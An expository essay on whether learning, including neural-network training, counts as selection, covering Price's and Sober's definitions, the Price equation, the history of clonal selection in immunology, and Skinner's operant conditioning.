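# Selectionist theories of learning and whether training a neural network is selection

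## What it means to say that learning is selection

Selectionist theories of learning hold that an organism learns much as a species evolves, in that variants arise first and feedback then keeps some of them at the expense of others. Biologists, psychologists and linguists have proposed such theories to explain antibody production, trained behaviour in animals, thought, the wiring of the brain and children's acquisition of grammar. Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, treated natural selection, the immune system's choice of antibodies and selective accounts of brain function as instances of one type of theory, which explains how one thing becomes adapted to another.

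The same vocabulary now appears in discussions of artificial neural networks, the systems behind current AI. In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed the *persona selection model*, a theory of why AI assistants behave so much like people. The announcement also describes such assistants as "grown" by their training, which fits oddly with selection, because a plant changes as it grows without anyone choosing it from among other plants. In the longer account, *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write that a language model first learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that later training "elicits and refines" one of them. "Elicits" suggests that training draws on an existing stock of characters, while "refines" suggests that it also changes the character. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*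 treats the strength of selection as something one can estimate, by working out which actions a "cognitive pattern" (a motivation, for instance) would lead to and how far those actions would give the pattern influence once the developers deploy the system.

Does training one network select anything, and if so, from among what? The same question arises for the older theories.

### Selection, instruction and the schoolroom

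Selection is change that happens because some existing variants survive or multiply more than others. Instruction is change in which the environment directly shapes the thing that changes, with no prior stock of variants to choose from. Suppose a woman needs a key for an old lock. She can try every key on a large ring until one turns, or she can take an impression of the lock and cut a key to match. Either way she ends up with a key that fits, and nobody could tell from the key which method she had used. Trying the keys is selection, because the right key already existed and she only had to find it, whereas cutting a new one is instruction, because information about the shape of the lock passed into the metal.

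Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, drew a related distinction in his book *The Nature of Selection* (1984), with the example of a room full of children who all read well. If the school admitted only children who could already read well, no child has changed, and the children all read well because of which ones were admitted. The school could instead have admitted anyone and taught each child to read. This would be developmental change, because each child would have changed.

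If a school admits only good readers, its admissions policy explains why every child in the room reads well. It does not explain why Anna, one of those children, reads well, since she would have read just as well had the school turned her away. Sober held that the same limit applies to natural selection. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, states the claim as follows: natural selection is in principle unable to explain why an individual organism has the traits it has rather than different ones. Bence Nanay attacked this position, and Helgeson replied that Nanay's criticism did not address it. The dispute matters here because learning happens to an individual. If Sober is right, saying that a network behaves as it does because training selected for that behavior explains nothing about the network unless we identify a population to which the network, or something inside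 it, belonged.

Selectionist theories of learning place the population inside the learner. A girl who learns to read changes by developing, not by being selected from among other girls. But her brain contains an enormous number of connections between nerve cells, and if learning keeps some of these and lets others wither, then the change in her is a change in the make-up of a population of connections. Both descriptions can be true because they apply at different levels, one to the girl and the other to her connections. Whether such a population exists inside the learner, and whether its members fare differently, are factual questions about brains.

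The two distinctions also don't line up exactly. Children in the room grow taller during the year, which is developmental change, but nobody instructs them in it. The environment supplies the food, not the shape they grow into. So showing that a change is not instruction is not enough to show that it is selection.

### Picking a subset and Darwinian multiplication

Biologists use the word "selection" differently from everyone else, and George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in London in the late 1960s, tried to bring the two uses together. His paper *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), which has the same title as Sober's book, dates from about 1971 and appeared two decades after his death. Price pointed out that to select originally meant to pick out a subset from a set by some criterion of preference or excellence. Choosing seven apples from a dozen is an example of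 what he called subset selection. Darwin gave the word another meaning, as Alfred Russel Wallace told him at the time. In natural selection, offspring are new entities, not a subset of their parents, and no intelligent agent does the choosing.

To find what these have in common, Price imagined a row of flasks, each holding a solution of a different strength, with an empty beaker beside each flask. Somebody pours a little or a lot from each flask into its beaker. If they pour more of the stronger solutions, the average strength across the beakers will ordinarily be higher than the average across the flasks. The apples fit this picture if each rejected apple is matched with an empty package. Offspring fit it too, because a beaker may end up holding more than its flask did, or a solution of a different strength. Selection in Price's general sense is any process that produces, from a first set,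 a corresponding second set in which the amounts are non-randomly related to some property of the original items.

Price's concept of selection is very broad. It includes the growth of well-formed crystals at the expense of irregular ones, the survival of teeth and pottery in the ground while softer things rot, and the suite in which Mussorgsky gave some of the pictures at an exhibition many bars of music and others none. Price also wrote, without arguing the point, that "trial-and-error learning is simply learning by selection". About the only thing he excluded was the random draw, which he illustrated with a housewife who buys "Selected Eggs" and then learns that somebody selected them at random.

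Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, set out a much stricter standard alongside Price's, taken from the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith. For Maynard Smith, a unit of evolution must have three properties. It multiplies. It has heredity, which means that there are several kinds and each produces its own kind. The heredity is also inexact, so new variants keep appearing. Fire multiplies, since each flame can start others, but flames do not pass on differences, so fire accumulates no adaptations. A mule does not meet the standard because it does not multiply. When units have all three properties and some of the inherited differences affect survival or fecundity, natural selection can occur, and many rounds of it make a Darwinian process. Fernando and colleagues found that most of the well-known "Darwinian" theories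 of the brain describe selection only in Price's sense. The economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, also started from Price's definition and distinguished subset selection from what they called generative selection.

In practice, the processes differ in how far they can go. Someone picking from a dozen apples can do no better than the best of them. Price saw that selection uses up the variation it depends on, so a process with many stages needs a continuing source of new variation.

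### The Price equation

Price also gave the idea a mathematical form. Take a set of items, each with a measured trait z (height, say, or the strength of a solution). Each item contributes some amount w to a second set, and w is its fitness. An item's contribution may differ from the item itself, and Δz is that difference. The Price equation then reads

mean(w) × Δmean(z) = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

where Δmean(z) is the change in the average trait from the first set to the second, and E means the average over all items. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the average of w times z minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when items with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness.

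The proof starts from the average trait in the second set, which is the fitness-weighted average of the new values, E(w(z + Δz)) / mean(w). Multiplying by mean(w) gives E(wz) + E(w Δz). Subtracting mean(w) × mean(z) leaves Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz), because Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − mean(w) × mean(z).

Suppose two items have traits of 1 and 3 and fitnesses of 1 and 3, respectively. If neither item changes, the second set has one part of trait 1 to three parts of trait 3, so the average trait rises from 2 to 2.5. In the Price equation, the average of w times z is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the product of the averages is 2 × 2 = 4, so the covariance is 1. Dividing by the mean fitness of 2 gives a rise of 0.5, all of it from the covariance. If the same two items instead have equal fitness and each trait increases by 0.5, the average again rises to 2.5, but the covariance is zero and the whole rise comes from E(w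 Δz). Someone who knew only the two averages could not tell the cases apart. The first case corresponds to Sober's school that selects its pupils at admission, and the second to his school that teaches them.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance the selection term and the remainder the transmission term. Fernando and colleagues include in the transmission term both random mutation and changes imposed by instruction from outside the population. The term weights each item's change by its fitness, so it matters which items change. If one item has trait 1 and fitness 1, and another has trait 3 and fitness 3, the new average is 3.25 when only the second item's trait increases by 1, and 2.75 when only the first item's does.

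The Price equation makes no predictions. It follows from definitions and bookkeeping, so it holds whatever the items do. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's answer that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that, and that the equation is similarly useful for defining selection. He adds that a covariance counts as selection only if w is a growth factor, a number that turns an item's share of the first set into its share of the second. Fernando and colleagues object that the equation is "dynamically insufficient" because it describes one step, and computing the next requires facts about the new distribution that the averages do not contain. Whether a process is selection merely because someone can write it in this form remains in dispute.

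### What one step of training does

An artificial neural network takes in numbers that encode a picture or some text and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The results are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer's results are the network's output. A large language model has billions of weights. Training changes the weights but not the structure of the network.

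To train the network, its developers need a measure of how badly it is doing. This is the loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the outputs they want. For any given weights one can calculate, for each weight separately, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its slope:

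θ(new) = θ(old) − η × ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Some authors write the same rule as climbing a performance function instead of descending a loss. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) does this, following the biological habit of treating fitness as something good. The negative of the performance function is a loss.

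The smallest possible network has one weight, θ, which multiplies its input. In this example, the input is 2, the desired output is 6, and the loss is the squared error. If θ starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 4, and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so a slightly higher weight would reduce it. With a learning rate of 0.05, the rule adds 0.8 and the weight becomes 1.8. The output is then 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. A second step takes the weight to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

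A trainer could use subset selection to reach the same weight as one step of gradient descent. Before looking at any data, she writes down three values for the weight, 0.5, 1 and 1.8, then tries each and keeps the best. The losses are 25, 16 and 5.76, so she keeps 1.8. The gradient step instead computes 1.8 from the single value 1 by finding which direction reduces the loss, without trying 1.8 or comparing it with other values. On the face of it, the gradient step is more like cutting a key to an impression than trying the keys on a ring.

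That first impression may be wrong. Developers usually compute the gradient by averaging the slopes from a small random batch of training examples, a method known as stochastic gradient descent, and Frank describes this as making gradient descent into a "quasi-population method". But every example in the batch tests the same weights. A single set of weights has no variance, and therefore no covariance, although Frank argues that the form he derives from the Price equation still describes its updates. The population might also consist of something other than sets of weights. Parts of the network might compete with one another, and so might the different outputs that a language model gives to one question.

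### Five questions for any supposed case of selection

The word "selection" can describe one part of a learning process but not another, so it helps to ask the same questions about each theory.

1. What is the population? Gardner separates the unit of selection, the kind of thing that has a fitness, from the arena of selection, the set within which the units count against each other. Darden and Cain require in addition that the individuals share an environment. They cite a remark of Sober's about two populations on opposite sides of the universe: one may outgrow the other, but if no common cause acts on both, they are not taking part in the same selection process.

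2. Does the variation exist before the feedback? Darden and Cain list variation that is already there among the preconditions of selection, and they do not mind how it came about. The keys on the ring pass this test. The key that the woman cut from the impression does not, because nothing of its shape existed until the lock had supplied it.

3. Is the variation blind? Variation is blind if the process that produces it has no information about which variants will succeed. This can come in degrees. A locksmith who arrives with a ring of keys all made for that brand of lock still has to try them, but much of the fit was in his choice of ring.

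4. Does the process copy anything? Apples in a basket are the same apples that were on the table. A Darwinian process needs replicators, things whose copies carry their differences forward. Where a theory speaks of strengthening, as theories of the brain often do, one has to ask whether a stronger connection amounts to more copies of something or is only the same connection with a larger number attached.

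5. Does the cycle repeat on what it kept? Price drew a population of fifteen points that first drift apart. Then most of them vanish, while five in one corner leave two or three successors each, and the drift begins again from there. After many such rounds the population can sit far from anywhere the original fifteen had been. Repetition also bears on Sober's claim about individuals, since each round settles the stock from which the next variants arise. A single round of selection can only thin out the stock it was given.

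## How selection replaced instruction in the theory of antibodies

Antibodies are proteins in the blood that stick to foreign substances, such as a toxin or the coat of a bacterium, and help the body clear them away. An antigen is any substance that leads the body to make antibodies against it. If someone injects a rabbit with a toxin that is new to it, antibodies to that toxin appear in its blood within a week or two, and a second injection months later brings more of them, faster. In a loose sense, the rabbit has learned to recognize the toxin. From the 1930s to the 1950s, most immunologists thought the antigen gave the antibody its shape. By the late 1960s, nearly all thought the body already had the right antibody and only made more of it. People who later proposed selectionist theories of the brain took this reversal as their model.

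### The antigen as a mould

The earliest theory of antibodies was, like the one eventually accepted, a theory of selection. In 1897 the German physician Paul Ehrlich suggested that cells carry side-chains on their surfaces for taking up nutrients. A toxin that happens to resemble a nutrient attaches to one of these side-chains, and the cell responds by making too many of them and shedding the surplus into the blood as antibodies. This counts as selection because the side-chains exist before the toxin arrives.

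*Darwinian Overtones* (Soderqvist, 1994) describes how Ehrlich's theory fell out of favour, in large part because of Karl Landsteiner's experiments in the 1920s. Landsteiner linked small synthetic chemicals to proteins and injected them into animals, which made specific antibodies to almost anything he tried. It seemed impossible that cells needed so many different side-chains to feed themselves. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight* (1994), Cohn, an immunologist who trained in the 1940s, puts the puzzle in terms of genes. Evolution keeps a gene because its protein is useful, so it was hard to see how an animal could have inherited genes for binding substances unlikely to exist in nature. Cohn thinks this puzzle made the rival theory so popular.

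The rival was template theory. Friedrich Breinl and Felix Haurowitz proposed a version in 1930, and the chemist Linus Pauling worked out the most advanced one in 1940. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines what it can bind. Pauling supposed that all antibodies start as the same kind of chain, which can fold in many ways. If an antigen were present during folding, the chain would fold around it and keep the complementary shape. One kind of chain could then produce antibodies to every antigen, including newly synthesized ones.

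Template theory made two testable claims, that antigen has to be present in any cell making antibody and that what an antibody binds depends on how its chain folded, not on which amino acids are in it. The theory also had a known weakness, because animals go on making antibody long after the antigen seems to have gone. Frank Macfarlane Burnet, an Australian virologist, and his colleague Frank Fenner tried to fix this by proposing that the antigen modifies certain enzymes in the cell and that the modified enzymes then reproduce. This added copying to the theory, but the antigen still determined the antibody's shape.

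### From selected molecules to selected cells

In 1954 Niels Jerne, at the Danish State Serum Institute in Copenhagen, was studying how viruses react with blood serum when he found activity that he attributed to "natural antibody", meaning antibody that an animal has before it meets the antigen. Forsdyke (2012), in *Immunology (1955-1975)*, traces Jerne's theory to this observation. Jerne published the theory in 1955 as *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation*. He proposed that the body is always making globulins, the class of blood proteins that includes antibodies, in an enormous variety of shapes. An antigen that enters the blood sticks to whichever globulins happen to fit it. A scavenging cell engulfs the antigen with the antibodies attached, and the antibodies pass to cells that can make more of the same kind, after which the antigen is no longer needed and the body can get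 rid of it.

Jerne later reckoned that a million different binding sites would be enough to explain how specific antibodies are. A millilitre of blood holds about 10¹⁷ globulin molecules, which leaves room for a great many copies of each. He also needed some way to remove antibodies that bind to the animal's own tissues. As Soderqvist reports, the theory explained why antibody production outlasts the antigen and why a second injection works so much better than the first. It also explained why antibodies made late in an immunization bind more tightly than early ones, which Jerne thought had "Darwinian overtones".

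The flaw in Jerne's theory was that it required cells to make new antibodies by copying old ones. Molecular biologists were coming to believe that cells use only nucleic acids, not other proteins, as templates for proteins. By Jerne's account, James Watson told him the idea stank. Burnet found it "so attractive, though obviously wrong", and spent some time working out why.

In 1957 Burnet and, independently, the American immunologist David Talmage avoided this problem by proposing that selection acts on cells instead of molecules. In Burnet's *clonal selection* theory, each lymphocyte (a kind of white blood cell) is committed to making one kind of antibody, which it carries on its surface as receptors. An antigen binds to the few lymphocytes whose receptors happen to fit it. Those cells divide into a large clone that secretes the antibody. The theory needs no mechanism for copying proteins,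 because cells already copy their genes when they divide.

Some microbiologists were already open to a selection theory. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each one to a virus that kills them. If the virus had caused some of the bacteria to become resistant, every culture should have had about the same number of survivors. The numbers varied widely, because in a few cultures a resistant mutant had arisen early and left many descendants before the virus was added. Cohn recalls that this result raised doubts about template theories in his New York department years before Jerne's paper.

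Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had worked on bacteria, defined the two kinds of theory in *Genes and Antibodies* (1959). He called a theory *instructive* if the antigen conveys the instructions for the antibody, and *elective* if the information is already in the organism and the antigen only sets the mechanism going. He divided his own version into nine propositions and said that only the fifth was central. It held that each maturing cell spontaneously makes a little of its own antibody. Another proposed that an immature cell is suppressed instead of stimulated when it meets its antigen. Because the antigens a young cell meets are mostly the body's own, this explained why animals don't usually attack their own tissues.

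### One cell at a time

In *Ideas in immunology* (2004), Gustav Nossal recalls that, as a research fellow in Burnet's laboratory, he thought clonal selection "a bit crazy" and suggested trying to disprove it by immunizing an animal against two antigens at once. If a single cell could make both antibodies, the theory would be wrong.

Lederberg was visiting Melbourne and knew how to handle single cells, so he and Nossal tested whether each cell makes only one antibody. They injected rats with killed bacteria of two strains of *Salmonella*, teased the lymph nodes apart, and isolated single cells in tiny droplets surrounded by oil. After four hours they added five to ten live, swimming bacteria of one strain to each droplet, and then the same number of the other. An antibody to a strain's flagella, the whip-like threads it swims with, stops the bacteria moving. *Antibody Production by Single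 Cells* (Nossal and Lederberg, 1958) supported the idea that one cell makes one antibody. Over four years Nossal and his colleagues went on to examine 3,628 antibody-producing cells, and only two acted on both strains. Nossal thinks these two either had two nuclei or made an antibody that happened to fit both strains.

This was good evidence for clonal selection but weaker evidence against template theory, because a defender of templates could say that each cell had happened to take up only one of the two antigens. Cohn and Edwin Lennox, however, had found some cells making two antibodies in rabbits immunized against two viruses. Lederberg considered this evidence convincing and suggested that the timing of the injections might explain why the results differed. He wrote in 1959 that it was not yet possible to choose between the two kinds of theory.

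Nossal and Gordon Ada later tested the template idea more directly. They injected rats with a highly radioactive antigen and laid cells that were making antibody to it against a photographic emulsion, where radioactivity leaves silver grains. One grain above the background would have meant four molecules of antigen. Across 216 cells the average was 0.4 grains below the background, so the cells contained no detectable antigen. This is very hard to explain if every antibody has to fold around an antigen.

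### Unfolding an antibody

Template theory also claimed that an antibody's specificity is in its fold. Biochemists already knew that some enzymes, once completely unfolded, would refold on their own and work as before. In 1964, Edgar Haber showed the same for fragments of rabbit antibody to the enzyme ribonuclease (*Recovery of Antigenic Specificity after Denaturation and Complete Reduction of Disulfides*). Whitney and Tanford (1965) repeated the test in *Recovery of Specific Activity after Complete Unfolding and Reduction*, using fragments of antibody to dinitrophenyl (DNP), a small synthetic group like those Landsteiner had used.

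They soaked the fragments for four hours in a strong solution of guanidine, which unfolds proteins, and a chemical that breaks disulfide bonds, the links between sulfur atoms that hold the folded chains in place. A chemical analysis of an ordinary fragment after the same treatment found no intact disulfide bonds. They then removed the unfolding agents and let the protein refold with no antigen present. The protein that stayed in solution recovered 14 to 24 percent of the original antibody's binding activity. Haber had recovered 20 and 27 percent in two trials.

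Much of the specificity returned when the chain refolded without the antigen. If the antigen had given the chain its fold, as template theory held, unfolding should have erased the specificity until the antigen was there to shape the chain again. The information must therefore have survived in the order of the amino acids, the only thing the treatment left intact.

The fragment recovered 20 percent of its activity, or nearer 8 percent counting the protein lost along the way. Even the lower figure is far more than chance would produce. The fragment has several disulfide bonds, and Whitney and Tanford calculated that if these had re-formed at random, at most one molecule in 1,575 would have regained its original structure. They also worried that a trace of DNP might have stayed stuck to the antibody and guided its folding, so they washed one sample until any contaminant would have been 800,000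 times more dilute. That sample recovered about as much of its activity as the others, after allowing for damage from the washing.

In another control, Whitney and Tanford tested whether DNP could act as a template. They unfolded ordinary rabbit globulin, which had no affinity for DNP, and let it refold in a hundredfold excess of DNP. The globulin acquired no detectable ability to bind DNP. This is also evidence against the template theory, though it would be stronger if conditions in a test tube were the same as those in a cell. Antibody fragments did bind DNP more tightly when they refolded with it present than when they refolded without it, which seemed to support the theory. But Whitney and Tanford thought that DNP had favoured good pairings between the fragment's two chains, which came from a mixture of slightly different antibodies, and had not altered how each chain folded.

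The refolding experiments ruled out Pauling's theory but did not prove clonal selection. Whitney and Tanford pointed out that the results also fitted a theory by Richard Schweet and Ray Owen, in which the antigen interferes with the reading of a single gene so that the cell makes many different chains. Lederberg had mentioned a difficulty for any theory in which the antigen dictates the sequence, which is that it is hard to see how a miscellaneous collection of chemicals could specify an order of amino acids. The most direct test came in 1976, when Nossal and Beverley Pike took cells from animals that nobody had immunized, picked out those whose receptors bound a given antigen, and grew each into a clone. The clone's antibody had the same specificity as the receptor on the original cell. Most immunologists had made up their minds long before then. Soderqvist dates the settlement to a symposium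 at Cold Spring Harbor in June 1967.

### Where the variety comes from

If the antibodies come first, Cohn's puzzle returns, because an animal does not have enough genes to encode millions of antibodies one by one. In 1976 Nobumichi Hozumi and Susumu Tonegawa found that two parts of an antibody gene that lie far apart in a mouse embryo's DNA are close together in a tumour cell that makes antibody. The embryo's DNA contains several collections of gene segments. As each lymphocyte matures, it joins one segment from each collection, chosen more or less at random, and cuts out the DNA in between, often adding or losing a few letters at the joints. It does this for both of the antibody's two kinds of chain, heavy and light, so a few hundred segments can yield millions of combinations. Lederberg had proposed in 1959 that the cell assembles its globulin gene at random, and had called this the least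 defensible of his nine propositions.

The number of lymphocytes limits how much of this variety an animal can use. Cohn notes that a mouse has about 10⁸ B cells, the lymphocytes that make antibody. If there were 10¹⁰ useful types, only one mouse in a hundred would have a given type, and that mouse would have a single cell of it, which could not multiply fast enough to stop an infection. He estimates that the repertoire protecting a mouse has around 10⁵ types.

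The first antibodies to a new antigen often fit it only roughly, and a second process improves them. Some of the B cells that have bound the antigen gather in *germinal centres*, clusters of rapidly dividing cells that form in lymph nodes and similar organs after an infection. There they alternate between a dark zone and a light zone. In the dark zone they divide, and their antibody genes mutate at about one letter in a thousand per division, far above the normal rate, in a process called *somatic hypermutation*. In the light zone they take up antigen with their altered receptors and compete for signals from helper T cells, another kind of lymphocyte. Cells that receive more help return to the dark zone and divide again, while many of the others die. Over a few weeks the antibodies bind more and more tightly, which is called *affinity maturation*.

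### Mutation and selection in the germinal centre

Most mutations make an antibody worse, so if B cells divided many times between tests, mutations should ruin a good receptor before selection could act on it. Yet in some germinal centres, the descendants of one B cell take over the whole cluster of about 2,000 cells within days, which immunologists call a clonal burst.

Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* that B cells temporarily stop mutating their antibody genes while they multiply rapidly, which preserves their affinity. At the usual rate, about a third of daughter cells should pick up a mutation in the heavy-chain gene at each division, so after ten divisions only 18 of 1,024 cells would still have the founder's version. In mice whose B cells carried coloured labels, the team found 12 germinal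 centres where one colour dominated and sequenced the cells. On average, about a third of the cells in the dominant family had identical heavy-chain genes. Simulations with a constant mutation rate matched the observed share in only 21 of 120,000 runs.

Pae and colleagues then forced a burst by making some B cells in living mice attract extra help from T cells. The mutation rate per division fell from 0.95 to 0.17 per thousand letters, and mutation stopped for the first 48 hours. Cells seem to mutate in a brief resting phase after dividing, and bursting cells skip that phase until their last division. In his 1959 paper, Lederberg had wondered whether cells might settle on a compromise, a mutation rate low enough that most of a growing clone stays the same. Pae and colleagues found a compromise in timing instead, with selected cells multiplying first and mutating afterwards.

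A second recent experiment tested how far selection controls the outcome. In *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026) engineered mice so that every germinal centre started from B cells with the same antibody, then sequenced 8,744 cells from 119 germinal centres. They separately measured how nearly every possible single amino-acid change affects that antibody's binding. Harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one.

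How often a change appeared in the germinal centres depended much more on how easily the DNA mutates at that site (rank correlation 0.67) than on how much the change improved affinity (0.22). Useful changes that required two mutations in the same three-letter codon hardly ever appeared, and cells that had been evolving for ten weeks still lacked the useful changes at sites that rarely mutate. Yet median affinity rose in 117 of the 119 germinal centres, to about ten times its starting value by day 20. In simulations with the same mutations but no selection, affinity fell about fivefold over the same time. Mutation therefore limits which improvements can arise, but selection among them is strong enough to outweigh the harmful mutations that keep occurring.

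### Which kind of selection this is

Selection acts on the B cells of one animal. The population is narrower within a germinal centre, where the cells compete with one another for help from T cells. The animal becomes immune as its cells change by selection, just as a girl's learning to read may involve selection among her neural connections.

The variation comes before the feedback. A lymphocyte has its receptor before it meets any antigen, and in the germinal centre a mutation exists before a helper T cell responds to the cell that carries it. The antigen starts the process that produces these mutations, but it does not determine what they are.

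As far as anyone knows, the variation is blind to the particular antigen present, but it is not uniform. DeWitt and colleagues found that mutations are generally more common in the loops of the antibody that make contact with antigens. Evolution has in effect concentrated mutations where a change is most likely to matter.

Burnet improved on Jerne in explaining copying. Cells copy their genes when they divide, so a better receptor spreads by inheritance, and in the germinal centre imperfect copying provides new variants for the next round. This meets all three conditions that Maynard Smith set for a unit of evolution. Burnet's original theory of 1957 falls slightly short of this, because he thought the random variation ended around birth, after which an antigen could only multiply clones from a fixed stock. The germinal centre repeatedly varies the cells it has kept and selects among them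 again, which makes it a Darwinian process in the strict sense and lets it produce antibodies that no cell in the animal had at the start.

### Bacteria that store a piece of the invader

Immunity can work by instruction. Many bacteria defend themselves against viruses with a system called CRISPR. When a virus injects its DNA, the bacterium can cut out a short piece, about thirty letters long, and insert it into a specific stretch of its own DNA. It later copies the piece into RNA, which guides a cutting enzyme to any DNA that matches. The bacterium's descendants inherit the piece and the protection it gives.

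By Lederberg's definition this is close to an instructive system, because the bacterium gets the information it needs to recognize the virus from the virus itself. Selection also plays a part, since in a typical infection most of the bacteria die and the few that stored a useful piece survive to multiply. Both terms of the Price equation would count, one for the change inside each survivor and one for the difference in survival.

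CRISPR also helps explain why animals could not make antibodies this way. An organism can build a match to DNA directly because copying DNA follows a simple rule for pairing letters. No such rule turns the shape of an arbitrary chemical into a gene for a protein that fits it, so an organism must already have the variants or generate them and see which work.

### From antibodies to brains

Jerne thought the lesson went beyond immunology. In 1966 he opened an account of his theory with Socrates' puzzle about learning. You cannot search for what you know, because you already have it. Nor can you search for what you don't know, because you would not know what to look for. Socrates concluded that learning is recollection. Jerne took the passage from the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard and, as Soderqvist quotes it, replaced "the truth" with "the capability to synthesize an antibody". With that change,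 the passage implies that the body cannot learn to make an antibody and must already have the capability.

The next year, Jerne's *Antibodies and Learning: Selection versus Instruction* turned this into a proposal about the brain. He argued that whenever something in biology resembled learning, scientists had first explained it by instruction and later by selection, as they had with the adaptation of species, resistant bacteria and antibodies. He suggested that the same might happen with the brain, and that what looks like learning might turn out to be the selection of something already there. Gerald Edelman, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of antibodies, later built a theory of the brain on this idea, and Jerne went on to compare the immune system with grammar.

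This argument from history is suggestive but weak. Jerne had only a handful of cases, and CRISPR, which was unknown in 1967, does not fit the pattern. In his Nobel lecture, Jerne remarked that a person has about 10¹² lymphocytes, at least ten times the number of neurons. A more important difference is that neurons in an adult brain hardly divide at all, whereas clonal selection works because a lymphocyte that fits an antigen can divide until there are thousands like it. A selectionist theory of the brain therefore needs something else that experience can multiply or keep.

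## Skinner's selection by consequences

Jerne proposed in 1967 that brains might learn by selection, but psychologists had already been describing trained animals in similar terms for decades. In their accounts, experience kept some of an animal's behaviors and discarded others.

In the 1890s Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, shut hungry cats in slatted crates with food outside. A cat could open the door by a simple act such as pulling a loop of string. At first it clawed and bit at everything and tried to squeeze out, until it happened to pull the loop. Each time Thorndike put it back, it usually got out a little sooner, and after many attempts it pulled the loop almost at once. Because the escape times fell gradually and unevenly, Thorndike doubted that the cats had worked anything out. He summed up such results in the *law of effect*: an act that brings satisfaction in a situation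 becomes more likely when that situation recurs, and an act that brings discomfort becomes less likely.

B. F. Skinner, the best-known of the behaviourists (psychologists who do not treat thoughts or wishes as causes of behaviour), wanted to see the process more directly than escape times allowed. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he describes an experiment with a hungry pigeon in a quiet box. The experimenter watches the bird's head against a scale on the far wall, picks a height that the head reaches only now and then, and opens a food tray whenever the head rises above it. The bird immediately begins to raise its head above that line more often. It also begins to reach greater heights, so the experimenter can raise the required height, and within a minute or two the head seldom drops below the original line.

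Skinner called this *operant conditioning* and the food a reinforcer. An *operant* is a class of responses that share an effect, such as all movements that lift the head above a certain height. He needed the class because any single response is over by the time the food arrives, so the food can only make later responses of that class more likely.

*Shaping* is operant conditioning in stages. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot on the wall, a trainer first feeds the bird when it turns slightly towards the spot, then only when it moves towards the spot, then only as it gets closer and closer, and finally only when its beak touches the spot. Waiting for the bird to peck the spot without this training might take days or weeks. Skinner reported that shaping usually takes two or three minutes, though the original probability of a peck may have been zero.

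The head-raising experiment matters for the comparison with evolution because, as the experimenter raises the line, the bird comes to lift its head higher than it ever did before training. Reinforcement could not produce this by only keeping some of the heights the bird already reached, so the bird's behaviour must also vary around whatever height the experimenter has just reinforced.

### Consequences in place of purposes

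In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner wrote that reinforcement selects or discards new forms of behaviour, just as mutations are selected or discarded by their consequences. Catania (2003), in *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior*, thinks this may be Skinner's earliest statement of the likeness between operant conditioning and natural selection. David Palmer quotes the passage in his foreword to a reissue of Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969).

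Skinner set out his general theory in a 1981 article, *Selection by consequences*, which the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* reprinted in 1984 with about twenty commentaries and his reply. The article treats human behaviour as the joint product of three kinds of selection. Natural selection shapes the species, operant conditioning shapes the individual's repertoire, and a third kind shapes cultures. In the third kind, someone finds a better way to make a tool or grow food, and the practice survives if it helps the group solve its problems. Skinner insisted that the effect on the group, not the reward to its members, drives cultural evolution. The anthropologist Marvin Harris disagreed in his 1984 commentary, arguing that practices mostly spread by benefiting individuals.

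Skinner thought that in each case selection explains what people usually attribute to a purpose. A species has eyes because earlier members that happened to see better were more likely to pass on the difference, not in order to see. A spider spins its web because similar behaviour caught food for spiders in the past. Likewise, Skinner recommended in his 1953 book saying that a man acts because of the consequences that have followed similar acts before, rather than because of those that will follow.

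Skinner applied this account to a hard case. When a pigeon has been trained to peck a spot and the spot is then removed, the bird goes back to the same place, raises its head and cocks its eye as if looking for it. Skinner argued that because seeing the spot had regularly come before food, the sight of it had become a reinforcer and had strengthened the movements that brought it into view. Those movements continue for a while after the spot is gone. This explanation does not require the bird to have the missing spot in mind, though it does not rule that out, and whether trained animals come to want the reinforcer is still an open question.

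A familiar objection to natural selection, that it is circular, also applies to the law of effect. If the fittest organisms are defined as those that survive, "survival of the fittest" is empty, and if a reinforcer is defined as whatever strengthens behaviour, so is the law of effect. The philosopher of science Alexander Rosenberg discussed fitness and reinforcement together in his 1984 commentary. The usual answer for reinforcement comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who pointed out in 1950 that one can identify a reinforcer with one response and then predict that it will strengthen others. For example, food that makes a rat press a lever should also make it run down an alley. This prediction is testable and generally holds, with some instructive exceptions.

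### A learning rule that yields the replicator equation

Skinner's comparison was verbal. Economists later found a mathematical form of it. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, started from a model of learning by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, in a version due to the economist John Cross. Suppose a pigeon faces several keys and pecks key i with probability p_i. If it pecks key i and earns a payoff R_i, a number between 0 and 1, then its probabilities change as follows:

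p_i (new) = p_i + R_i (1 − p_i)

p_j (new) = p_j − R_i p_j, for every other key j

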